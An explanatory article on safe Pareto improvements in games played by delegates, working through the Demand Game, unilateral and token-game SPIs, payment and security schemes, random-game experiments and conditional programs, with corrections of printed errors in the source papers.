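# Safe Pareto improvements in games played by delegates

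## The Demand Game: how changed instructions can remove the cost of war

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the instructions several parties give their delegates that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever the delegates would have done under the old instructions. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), presented at a conference on multi-agent systems, and published a longer version under the same title in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2022). The idea grew out of surrogate goals, an earlier proposal for deflecting threats made against AI systems.

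A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off, and it is strict if at least one party gains. A safe Pareto improvement is certain to make nobody worse off, whatever would have happened without it. An ordinary bargain may be better for everyone only on average, or only if the parties have guessed correctly what would have happened otherwise.

Each party with a stake in the game, called a principal, has a representative play it for them. The representative may be a person under contract or a piece of software. Principals delegate because they trust the representative's judgement of the game more than their own, so the default instruction is to play as well as possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives pursue whatever goal their instructions give them, whereas most economic work on delegation is about agents who have interests of their own.

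### Two countries and a desert

Between the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia lies a desert in which geologists have just found oil. Both countries want to annex it. Each parliament hands the decision to a commission, led by Alice in one country and by Bob in the other, and each commission has four possible actions:

- DM, "demand with military": invade the desert.
- RM, "refrain with military": yield the desert but arm the existing border.
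- DL, "demand with leader": claim the desert by sending only the head of state.
- RL, "refrain with leader": neither claim the desert nor arm.

In the 2021 paper the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's payoff first in each cell and Bobbesia's second.

| | Bob: DM | Bob: RM | Bob: DL | Bob: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: DM | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Alice: RM | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
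| Alice: DL | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Alice: RL | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries invade, they go to war and each gets −5. An armed country can overrun an unarmed one, so the payoffs in the corners are 5 for the armed country and −5 for the unarmed one. If both countries are unarmed and both claim the desert, there is no war and each gets 1.

An action is strictly dominated if some other single action does better against everything the opponent might do. Oesterheld and Conitzer write that both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, but on these payoffs only RM does. Against Bob's four actions in turn, RM earns Alice 0, 1, 5 and 5, while DL earns −5, −5, 1 and 2, and RL earns −5, −5, 0 and 1. DM only ties with DL and RL if Bob invades, since all three then earn −5. The error is harmless because RM's dominance is enough to rule out both unarmed actions.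 In Oesterheld and Conitzer's draft of the journal article, dated 30 December 2021, each country's payoff from war is −3 instead of −5 and every other payoff is the same, so DM strictly dominates the unarmed actions as well.

Once DL and RL are gone, only the top left quarter of the table remains. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by switching alone. This smaller game has two in which nobody randomises, one where Alice demands and Bob refrains, and one where the roles are reversed. Each country prefers the one in which it gets the desert. In a third equilibrium, both sides randomise. Game theorists have no generally accepted rule for choosing among several equilibria, so even able representatives can end up at war if Alice plays for her favourite while Bob plays for his.

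### The changed instruction

The two parliaments can do better without working out how Alice and Bob would have played. Each gives its commission an instruction in two parts, on condition that the other parliament does the same. The first part restricts the choice to the unarmed actions, DL and RL. The second changes what the commission is to care about: it must treat a clash of unarmed claims, (DL, DL), as if it were war. In truth that outcome is worth 1 to each country. The representatives are to act as though it were worth −5, and a contract that fines them accordingly would give them reason to. They now face this game:

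| | Bob: DL | Bob: RL |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: DL | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| Alice: RL | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game has the same payoffs for Alice and Bob as the armed part of the original game, and only the names of the actions differ. They therefore have the same reasons for pressing or yielding. If they would have gone to war, they now both send their leaders, each representative pays a fine, and each country gets 1 instead of −5. If Alice would have taken the desert while Bob held back, she still takes it, and the countries get 2 and 0, as they would have anyway.

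If the parliaments only banned armies and left the true payoffs in place, one country could end up worse off. DL would earn 1 against DL and 2 against RL, while RL would earn 0 and 1 respectively. Both commissions would therefore claim the desert, and each country would get 1 for certain. That beats war, but it is worse for Aliceland if it would otherwise have won the desert, worth 2, and worse for Bobbesia in the opposite case. The false valuation keeps the commissions' bargaining as it was, so neither country gives up an advantage it might have had.

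### Why no probabilities

If the parliaments could estimate the probability of each default outcome, they could simply calculate each country's expected payoff and sign an agreement that gives both a little more. Oesterheld and Conitzer reject this approach for two reasons. First, principals delegate because they cannot or will not analyse the game themselves. Second, when a game has several equilibria, there is no agreed procedure for assigning a probability to each outcome. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known.

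The Demand Game is symmetric, so one could object that its only symmetric equilibrium is the natural prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that some games have an obvious equilibrium like this. They reply that they chose a symmetric example only for simplicity, and that in many games it remains unclear which equilibrium to expect.

Even if each side had a forecast, the forecasts might conflict, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Suppose Aliceland gives its own victory a probability of 0.7 and Bobbesia's victory 0.3, so that it expects 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If Bobbesia is equally optimistic about itself, it also expects 1.4. No outcome of the Demand Game gives the two countries more than 2 in total, so no agreement can give both countries what each expects without one. Each country also has a motive to overstate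 its confidence in victory, since this lets it ask for more. An SPI avoids the dispute because it requires no forecasts.

A safe Pareto improvement requires certainty instead of a forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to the position of a principal who can imagine several models of how the representatives think but has no probabilities for them. She can still rank one instruction above another if it does at least as well under every model and better under some.

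### The definition and the two assumptions

Let G be the original game and u the principals' true payoffs. A subset game G′ is a game in which each representative may use only some of the original actions, possibly with quite different payoffs to pursue. Write Π(G) for the outcome the representatives reach when told to play G. The principals do not know this outcome in advance, so Π(G) is a random variable, though one to which they need attach no particular odds. Then:

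- G′ is an SPI on G if u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every principal, with certainty.
- G′ is a strict SPI if, in addition, u_i(Π(G′)) > u_i(Π(G)) with positive probability for some principal i.

The second condition, as given here, corrects a misprint. The conference paper and the journal article both have the same term, u_i(Π(G′)), on each side of the inequality, which no game could satisfy. Both conditions use the true payoffs u, not the payoffs written into the new instructions. The feigned −5 affects how Alice and Bob behave, but it isn't counted when judging whether their countries are better off.

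The definition compares two outcomes, but the representatives will only ever produce one of them, so nothing follows from the definition alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore link the outcomes with two assumptions about how representatives play.

The first assumption is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action from the game does not change what they do. The second part is the stronger claim. It rules out, for instance, a representative who favours an action because it beats many bad alternatives. By applying the assumption repeatedly, the principals can remove actions from a game until none that remain are strictly dominated.

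The second assumption is that the representatives play two fully reduced games in matching ways if the games are isomorphic. Isomorphic games have the same strategic structure and differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. A one-to-one renaming Φ of each player's actions is an isomorphism if u_i(a) = λ_i · u′_i(Φ(a)) + c_i for every outcome a and player i, where λ_i is a positive number. The 2021 version required identical payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer thought the extension to rescaled payoffs "extremely plausible" and left it out only for simplicity, but the journal article includes it.

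The second assumption requires only that representatives' play match under at least one isomorphism between two games. Requiring it to match under every isomorphism would be impossible in some games with symmetries. For example, Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself when Rock is renamed Paper, Paper is renamed Scissors and Scissors is renamed Rock, so representatives who played Rock would also have to play Paper in the same game. The weaker assumption works just as well for finding SPIs, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism between two games is a Pareto improvement, all of them are.

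### Outcome correspondence and Theorem 3

Both assumptions have the form "if the representatives reach this outcome in one game, they reach one of these outcomes in the other". Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a belief an outcome correspondence. Let Φ now assign to each outcome of G a set of outcomes of G′. They write G ~_Φ G′ if Π(G′) lies in Φ(Π(G)) with certainty. The prediction is exact when the set contains one outcome and empty of information when it contains every outcome of G′. The set itself can also be empty, which means that the representatives are believed never to reach that outcome of G.

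Every game corresponds to itself. If G corresponds to G′ under Φ, then G′ corresponds to G under the inverse of Φ. If G corresponds to a second game and the second corresponds to a third, then G corresponds to the third. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) later examined the related case of a single principal who decides which game a group of agents will play.

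By Theorem 3 of the journal article, G′ is an SPI on G if and only if some outcome correspondence Φ from G to G′ is Pareto-improving, meaning that for every outcome a of G, each outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every principal.

For one direction, if the new outcome always lies in Φ(Π(G)), and everything in that set is at least as good as Π(G), then the new outcome is at least as good as the old. For the other direction, if G′ is an SPI, then u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty. (The printed proof has this inequality the wrong way round.) Let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of G′ that are at least as good as a for everyone. This Φ is Pareto-improving by construction, and the inequality ensures that the new outcome always lies in Φ(Π(G)).

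The second half of that argument is little more than the definition in other notation. The theorem earns its keep through the first half, since it allows a proof to proceed by short steps, each of which needs only one of the two assumptions. For the Demand Game there are two stages:

1. RM strictly dominates DL and RL for both countries. By the elimination assumption, used four times, the full game corresponds to the armed game with actions DM and RM. Outcomes that involve an unarmed action map to the empty set, and the rest map to themselves.
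2. Neither remaining action dominates the other, so the armed game is fully reduced. So is the replacement game. The renaming of DM as DL and RM as RL is an isomorphism between them, with λ = 1 and c = 0 for both players, and it is the only one. By the second assumption, play in the two games matches.

Chained together, the two stages give the following correspondence, with true payoffs throughout.

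| Default outcome | Payoffs | New outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (DM, DM) | −5, −5 | (DL, DL) | 1, 1 |
| (DM, RM) | 2, 0 | (DL, RL) | 2, 0 |
| (RM, DM) | 0, 2 | (RL, DL) | 0, 2 |
| (RM, RM) | 1, 1 | (RL, RL) | 1, 1 |

No row makes either country worse off, so by Theorem 3 the replacement game is an SPI. It is strict if war had any chance of happening by default.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of the two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The elimination assumption alone fixes the default at mutual defection, so an instruction to cooperate is an SPI without needing the second assumption. In the Demand Game, no single agreed outcome is guaranteed to be at least as good for both countries as the default. It would have to be worth 2 to Aliceland and 2 to Bobbesia to match each side's best case, and the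 countries never have more than 2 to share.

A numerical example shows the size of the gain, though the argument does not depend on it. Suppose the representatives play the equilibrium in which both randomise, and each demands with probability p. Demanding earns −5p + 2(1 − p) and refraining earns 1 − p, which are equal when p = 1/6. War then has probability 1/36, and each country's expected payoff is 5/6. Under the new instructions each representative still demands with probability 1/6, but when both demand, each country gets 1 instead of −5. This adds 6 × 1/36 = 1/6 to each country's expected payoff, bringing it to 1.

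If war gives each country a payoff of −3, as in the December 2021 draft, each side demands with probability 1/4 in equilibrium, war has probability 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 3/4 to 1. Both calculations give 1 because the countries' payoffs in the replacement game always total 2, and symmetric play splits that equally. The guarantee also covers other ways of playing, though the gain varies. If the two representatives each toss a fair coin, each country's expected payoff is −1/2 by default and 1 under the new instructions. If they always settle on Alice's victory, the new instructions leave both countries' payoffs unchanged.

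Later papers differ on whether the two assumptions are part of the definition of an SPI. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) still treats them as assumptions and applies them to promises whose breach an observer of the game can detect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper builds them into the definition, so that one game is an SPI on another if, after reduction, the two are isomorphic and the isomorphism is a strict Pareto improvement. This makes SPIs easier to look for, because only the payoff tables matter, but it also obscures the question of whether real representatives behave as assumed. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines SPIs more broadly, as any transformation of the players' strategies that guarantees a Pareto improvement.

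### How well the assumptions hold up

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue informally that the two assumptions are consistent by describing representatives who satisfy both. Each representative has a book in which every page shows one fully reduced game and gives a recommended action. No two pages show isomorphic games, and every fully reduced game is isomorphic to one in the book. Given a game, the representative removes the strictly dominated actions, finds the matching page, translates the labels and plays the recommended action. If several translations are possible, all representatives use the same rule to pick one.

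Such representatives meet the elimination assumption because strict elimination ends in the same reduced game whatever the order. They meet the second assumption because they look up isomorphic games on the same page. Alice's and Bob's books may give conflicting advice, so the two can still end up at war. The construction shows that the assumptions are compatible, but it isn't evidence that commissions or software agents actually reason this way.

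The isomorphism assumption is the more questionable of the two. It implies that the names of actions don't affect play, but Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on focal points, options that stand out because of their names or surroundings rather than their payoffs. A negotiator may well press harder when the penalty for a clash is a fine than when it is a war, even if the payoffs are equal. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects play belongs in the description of the game, and that one would have to translate it along with the actions or else not apply the assumption. They then assume that there is no relevant context. This protects the theorem but limits it to fewer cases, and principals are left to judge whether their delegates, human or software, will treat a feigned war like a real one.

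A failure here would matter only because it could change how the payoff is divided between the two countries. If Alice would have won the desert by default but yields under the new instructions, Aliceland's payoff drops from 2 to 0. The countries' combined payoff cannot fall, because every outcome of the replacement game is worth 2 in total and no default outcome is worth more.

The elimination assumption has a more conventional pedigree, since an action that falls to repeated strict elimination appears in no Nash equilibrium. It is tempting to extend it to weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, but may tie. The extension leads to contradictions, because the result can depend on the order of removal. Consider a small game in which the row player chooses T, M or B and the column player L or R:

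| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If T is eliminated first, R weakly dominates L and the column player must choose R, but if B is eliminated first, L weakly dominates R and the column player must choose L. An assumption that allowed both eliminations would therefore imply that the same representative is certain to play R and certain to play L. This is also why the tie in the 2021 payoff table was worth checking. If DM had been the only action to beat DL and RL, the elimination would have relied on weak dominance, and the derivation would have failed at its first stage.

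In other respects, the assumptions could safely be stronger. Suppose Alice had an extra action, DM′, that gave both countries the same payoffs as DM against Bob's armed actions but slightly different payoffs against his unarmed ones. The two assumptions would no longer yield a worthwhile SPI, although the strategic problem would have hardly changed. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a further assumption, allowing the removal of duplicate actions, would restore the usual result.

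Finally, the representatives must play the game once, choosing simultaneously, and must not be able to make binding commitments or delegate to others, although the parliaments themselves need the power to commit. Strict dominance is a good guide to behaviour only under these conditions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two representatives who could each commit to cooperate if the other did might well cooperate, although cooperation is strictly dominated. Likewise, if Alice and Bob could bind each other to stay unarmed, the default outcome might be one that the elimination assumption rules out.

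## Which games can be improved: one-sided instructions, token games and payments

In the Demand Game, both parliaments have to change their instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that in some games one principal can produce an SPI alone. They call such an SPI unilateral, meaning that every other principal keeps the full set of actions and the true payoffs. The other principals need not delegate at all, since they can choose their own actions after seeing the first principal's instruction.

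### Temptation and control

Their example is the Complicated Temptation Game. Two principals each deploy a robot. Each robot works on Project 1 or Project 2, and both do better if they work on the same one. Robot 2 also manages a resource that both robots need, and either controls Robot 1's access tightly (C) or leaves access free (F). Robot 1 either tries to steal the resource (T, for temptation) or refrains (R). The table gives the payoffs from the draft that Oesterheld and Conitzer circulated in December 2021, with Robot 1's actions across the top, Robot 2's down the side and Principal 1's payoff first in each cell:

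| | T1 | T2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| C2 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| F1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 3, 5 | 2, 2 |
| F2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 3, 2 | 5, 3 |

(The accompanying story has Principal 1 prefer Project 1, but this table gives her more from Project 2. In the journal article she gets 4 on Project 1 and 2 on Project 2. The argument is the same.)

Both T actions strictly dominate both R actions, so Robot 1 steals. Robot 2 then does better with tight control, which leaves only the top left quarter. The robots still have to settle on a project there, and eliminating dominated actions can't help them further.

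Suppose Principal 1 forbids theft and changes nothing else. Robot 2 then has no reason for tight control, and play moves to the bottom right quarter. Principal 2's payoffs there are all 1 higher than in the top left quarter, so his robot's incentives are unchanged. Principal 1's payoffs rise unevenly, from 2, 1, 1 and 4 to 3, 2, 3 and 5. By default, Robot 1 does better on Project 1 only if Robot 2 chooses that project with a probability above 3/4, but the threshold is now 2/3. The choice of project could therefore change. A move from Project 2 to Project 1 could lower Principal 1's payoff from 4 to 3, and the opposite move could lower Principal 2's payoff from 4 to 3.

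So she also has to change her robot's payoffs. She tells it to value the four honest outcomes as it would have valued the corresponding dishonest ones:

| | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| C2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| F1 | 2, 5 | 1, 2 |
| F2 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

Without C1 and C2, this game is isomorphic to the default one. Both principals' true payoffs increase in every case: (2, 4) becomes (3, 5), (4, 2) becomes (5, 3), and the two mismatches worth (1, 1) become (3, 2) and (2, 2).

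A principal with this much power to commit may not need an SPI. She could order Robot 1 to play R2, Robot 2's best reply would be F2, and she would get 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this analysis for many situations, but argue that she often cannot count on a best reply. Under R2 Principal 2 gets 3, which is less than the 4 he would have had if the robots had settled on Project 1, and he may retaliate. He may have committed in advance to punishing such manoeuvres, or he may want a reputation for resisting coercion. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to the Ultimatum Game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Standard theory has the second person accept almost nothing, yet in experiments people often end up with an equal split. A reputation for going along with SPIs, on the other hand, is worth having. Their argument depends on the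 threat of retaliation, and against an opponent who will certainly make the best of whatever she commits to, the plain commitment gives her a higher payoff.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper, a principal chooses a game for others to play. She may want to favour one of the players, serve the preferences they share, or serve her own. She can't predict how any of the games will end, so she compares them using assumed correspondences between their outcomes. For example, a mediator who cares only about avoiding war could choose the unarmed version of the Demand Game without predicting how either version would end.

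### How hard it is to find one

The search for SPIs built from changed instructions has two stages. The first removes strictly dominated actions, which is quick. The second looks for a way to match the surviving actions with actions of the original game so that every surviving outcome maps to one at least as good for every player. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in Theorem 9 that deciding whether such a match exists is NP-complete, even with two players and even for unilateral SPIs. A proposed match is easy to check, but no known method finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The proof starts from subgraph isomorphism, the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether a small network occurs inside a larger one. A payoff table can record which points of a network are linked, so a method that found SPIs quickly would also find the small network quickly.

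The search gets harder as the reduced game grows. If the players have m actions in total and l of them survive elimination, the search takes time on the order of m^l. For the Demand Game, this is 8⁴, or 4,096, which is easily manageable for a computer.

The problem becomes easy if the principals can invent new actions. In a token game, the representatives choose among meaningless labels, and the principals agree in advance how to translate each combination of labels into a real outcome or a lottery over such outcomes. In the armed half of the Demand Game, for example, the representatives choose between "token demand" and "token refrain" and pursue the same payoffs as before. If both choose "token demand", the principals carry out (RM, RM), worth 1 to each, instead of a war. Every other combination leads to the same outcome as before.

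An SPI now exists whenever the representatives might reach an outcome that some lottery would improve on for everyone. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve in polynomial time, can check whether each outcome has such a lottery. If it does, the principals replace the outcome with that lottery. They leave the other outcomes unchanged.

Token games require more of the parties, who must observe the labels and then carry out a joint plan. The coordination must also not change the value of the outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. The winner is admired for taking a grave risk, and that admiration may vanish if the drivers coordinated beforehand.

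### The price of safety

Even with tokens, an SPI can leave both principals with less than an ordinary bargain would. In another of the journal article's games, each player has actions a, b and c. Removing c, which is strictly dominated for both, leaves a game like Chicken in which (a, b) and (b, a) are worth (4, 0) and (0, 4). The outcome (c, c) is worth (3, 3). If the representatives reach (a, b) and (b, a) half the time each, each principal averages 2, while an agreement always to play (c, c) would give each 3.

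No SPI can give the players an average of (3, 3). Their highest possible total is 6, and only (3, 3) reaches it, so an average of (3, 3) requires that outcome every time. But no lottery makes both players at least as well off as (4, 0) and one of them better off, and the same is true of (0, 4). An SPI therefore has to leave both outcomes as they are. In this case, each principal gives up an average gain of 1 in exchange for the SPI's guarantee, which is all they could have gained.

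There is no such loss in the armed half of the Demand Game, where Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any average improvement has an SPI with the same expected payoffs. The efficient outcomes there all lie on the straight line between (2, 0) and (0, 2), whereas (3, 3) lies well beyond the line between (4, 0) and (0, 4).

### Promises that others can check

All these schemes except the crudest disarmament require one party to trust what goes on inside another party's representative. Bobbesia can see whether Alice sends an army, but has more trouble seeing whether she really treats a clash of leaders as a war. If a principal decides for himself, there is no instruction to inspect. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore consider only promises whose breach an observer of the game can detect, so that courts or reputation can enforce them. They published the final version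 at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026.

The simplest such promise is disarmament, an agreement not to use certain actions. Deciding whether any disarmament yields an SPI is again NP-complete. Even checking a proposed one is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. If the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can promise a joint response to it. An SPI then exists whenever an inefficient outcome survives elimination.

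They also study token games, but without false payoffs. The players play the token game themselves and care about what they will actually get. In the example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each claims the full seaway (F) or only the disputed part (P), by navy (N) or by announcement (A). PA strictly dominates both full claims, so PN and PA remain. Each default payoff v then becomes 0.6v + 2:

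| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (PN, PA) | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | (FN, FA), worth (8, −1), with probability 2/3; otherwise (FA, FN), worth (−1, 8) |
| (PA, PN) | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | the same lottery with the roles reversed |
| (PA, PA) | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | (PA, PA) with probability 0.2; (FN, FA) and (FA, FN) with 0.4 each |
| (PN, PN) | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | (PA, PA) or (PN, PN), with equal probability |

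The workshop version of the paper gives −5.5 in the last case, which does not fit the formula and would make the two games differ in structure.

War becomes milder here but does not disappear. The players act on the true payoffs, so the clash must remain bad enough to deter them as much as before. In the Demand Game, this kind of token game achieves nothing. No lottery improves on (2, 0) or (0, 2) for both countries, so the rescaling must leave 2 at 2 and 0 at 0. Because the rescaling is linear, fixing those two values also leaves war at −5.

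### Burning, paying and betting

In a later paper Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the players of such token games more to promise with. Payments are the easiest to follow. In Chicken with Concede, Player 2 has an extra action, Concede, that Swerve strictly dominates:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The players agree on a token game in which each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

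| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Token Dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Token Swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves, they carry out (Dare, Concede), worth (8, 0), and Player 1 pays 3 to Player 2. They carry out the same outcome if the roles are reversed or both swerve, but she pays 5 in the first case and 4 in the second. If both dare, they draw lots between a real crash, with probability 5/12, and both swerving, which gives each an average of −2. No rescaling that treats the players alike can make the crash better than this, because a player who dares while the other swerves must keep at least 5 and no outcome has a total above 8. If each player dares with probability 1/6, as in the symmetric equilibrium, their combined expected payoff rises from 16/3 to 23/3.

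Payments also relax the limit in the game with (3, 3). The players can carry out (c, c) and have the second player pay the first 2, which gives (5, 1). Both players prefer this to (4, 0).

Burning utility, which means destroying value on purpose, can help when a rescaling calls for one player's payoff to rise while the other's stays the same, and no lottery gives exactly that pair. In one of the paper's examples, the rescaling turns a default payoff of (4, 0) into (5, 0). The players carry out an outcome worth (5, 5), and then Player 2 destroys 5. This leaves Player 2 no worse off than by default and preserves the game's structure. In two-player games where ordinary tokens yield no SPI, burning can help at most one player.

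Neither method helps in Symmetric Chicken, the game above without Concede. Every outcome except the crash already has the maximum total of 6. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the players sell a security to an outside bettor beforehand. Whatever the tokens, the players commit to carry out an outcome with a total of 6 and to make payments that leave each of them with the default payoff. If both choose "token dare", they don't actually crash, but each still ends up at −9, and the remaining 6 − (−18) = 24 goes to whoever holds the security. If the buyer expects each player to dare with probability 1/6, the security is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. The players split that price, and their total expected payoff rises from 16/3 to 6.

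The same device works on the Demand Game. Payments alone do not work there because three of the four armed outcomes already have the highest possible total payoff. With war at −5 for each country, the security pays 12 if there is a token war. At the symmetric equilibrium, this has probability 1/36, so the security is worth 12 × 1/36 = 1/3. Each country's expected payoff rises from 5/6 to 1, as it did under the changed instructions.

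This sale is an SPI for the players at any positive price, but the buyer is making an ordinary bet and, unlike the players, has to estimate how likely it is to pay off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such an SPI is available almost whenever the game is not one of pure division, under three conditions: the players make no other commitments before the sale, the buyer has no influence on play, and the players learn the price only afterwards. The security gives the buyer a stake in the game, since he profits if the players clash, although Sauerberg and Oesterheld regard him as unproblematic because he has no inherent stake. In a dispute between states, the result would depend heavily on the condition that he cannot interfere. All the payment schemes also assume that players can transfer utility without loss or limit.

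### What random games show

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games at each size from 3×3 to 9×9, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game and method, they checked whether an SPI exists and calculated how much the best one adds to the players' total payoff, assuming all outcomes of the reduced game are equally likely. The mean gains appear to include games without an SPI as zeros.

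| Method | Games with an SPI | With stronger dominance | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 10.0% | 0.044 |
| … with payments | 10.1% | 13.8% | 0.050 |
| Changed payoffs for representatives | 6.4% | 8.5% | 0.042 |
| … with duplicate actions | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.048 |
| … with payments | 12.1% | 18.1% | 0.053 |
| Token games | 9.0% | 13.5% | 0.046 |
| … with burning | 10.6% | 16.4% | 0.049 |
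| … with payments | 46.3% | 51.6% | 0.151 |

The mean gain applies under the ordinary dominance assumption. The stronger assumption also removes an action if a random mix of others beats it. For example, if two actions pay 3 and 0 in opposite circumstances, tossing a coin between them averages 1.5, so an action that always pays 1 is removed. The paper reports a relative increase of 11.3% to 53.4% in how often SPIs exist, though its appendix gives 54.1% for token games with burning.

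Token games with payments seem to improve far more games than any other method, but 71% of their SPIs benefit only one player. They let both players gain in about 13% of games, hardly more than changed payoffs with payments do.

Token games also leave the players more to disagree about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked at games where the players' favourite SPIs differ and both could gain, and measured how much of her own best gain a player keeps if the other player gets his favourite. With changed payoffs she keeps 46% on average, or 75% if the principals may also duplicate actions, compared with 15% for ordinary token games and 9% for token games with payments. At the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, the shares are 82%, 92%, 68% and 62%, in the same order. Such disputes are also far rarer with changed payoffs, arising in 0.2% of all games against 8.4%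 for token games with payments. These measurements assume that each player knows what every SPI is worth to the other, which makes the bargaining look easier than it would be.

It is doubtful how far these results carry over to real disputes. Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution instead gave similar results, but the payoffs were still independent of one another, and in a real conflict they are not. When two countries divide a fixed prize, several outcomes have exactly the same total payoff, which almost never happens with independent random draws. Equal totals are why payments fail in the Demand Game, where changed payoffs succeed, so the ranking in the table could be reversed for the disputes that motivated the idea. Larger random games also contain fewer dominated actions, and there is no reason to think that real conflicts follow the same pattern. The experiment also assumes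 that players treat isomorphic games alike and keep their promises, which sampling payoff tables cannot test.

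## Whether each principal would agree: conditional programs and renegotiation

Most SPIs need every principal's consent, and a principal who adopts one alone can end up worse off. For example, if Aliceland restricts its commission to unarmed actions while Bobbesia invades, Aliceland gets −5. Each parliament therefore makes its instruction conditional on the other's. A parliament could also give a very different instruction, and the definition of an SPI doesn't determine which it would prefer.

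### Programs that read each other

Game theorists model conditional instructions with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action. R. Preston McAfee described a simple example for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1984. His program, now nicknamed CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Macé and colleagues (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, compare it with programs that always cooperate or always defect:

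| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2, and a player who switches to DefectBot gets only 1 because the codes no longer match. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, unlike in the ordinary game. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot.

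Theorem 1 of Oesterheld and Conitzer's journal article applies the same device to SPIs. A principal's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. If the default gives every principal at least its threat point, any SPI can be played in equilibrium. Each principal submits a program that gives the SPI's instruction if the other programs match it, and otherwise gives whatever instruction hurts the deviator most. A deviator then gets at most its threat point. Nobody gains by deviating, because the SPI gives each principal at least as much as the default does.

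In the Demand Game each country's threat point is 0. If Bobbesia invades, the most Aliceland can get is 0, by yielding the desert and arming its border, and that action never earns it less than 0. If the commissions play the equilibrium in which both randomise, each country expects 5/6 by default and the condition holds. If they toss coins, each country expects −1/2 and the condition fails. The SPI is still an equilibrium in that case because each of its outcomes gives both countries at least 0, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

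Many other arrangements are equilibria for the same reason. For example, both parliaments could submit a program that always gives Aliceland the desert if the other program matches and invades if it doesn't. Bobbesia would get 0 and could do no better by deviating. The theorem shows that self-interested principals could stick to an SPI once they had all settled on it, but not that they would settle on it. Failing to settle could also be harmful. If the two parliaments submitted slightly different programs of this kind, each program would treat the other as a deviation, and both would invade.

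### Which SPI to ask for

Principals who all want an SPI may still disagree about which one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and illustrate it by adding to the Demand Game an action that lets Aliceland annex the desert peacefully. The principals can now replace war either with the clash of unarmed claims, worth 1 to each country, or with peaceful annexation, worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia if the desert has its usual value. Either is better for both countries than war, which is worth −5 to each. But Aliceland prefers the annexation and Bobbesia the even outcome, so they face another bargaining problem.

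Appeals to fairness do not always lead to agreement. Macé and colleagues describe two parties who would rather draw lots for a territory than fight over it. One accepts only a lottery that matches each side's chance of winning the war, the other accepts only even odds, and they fight if neither gives way.

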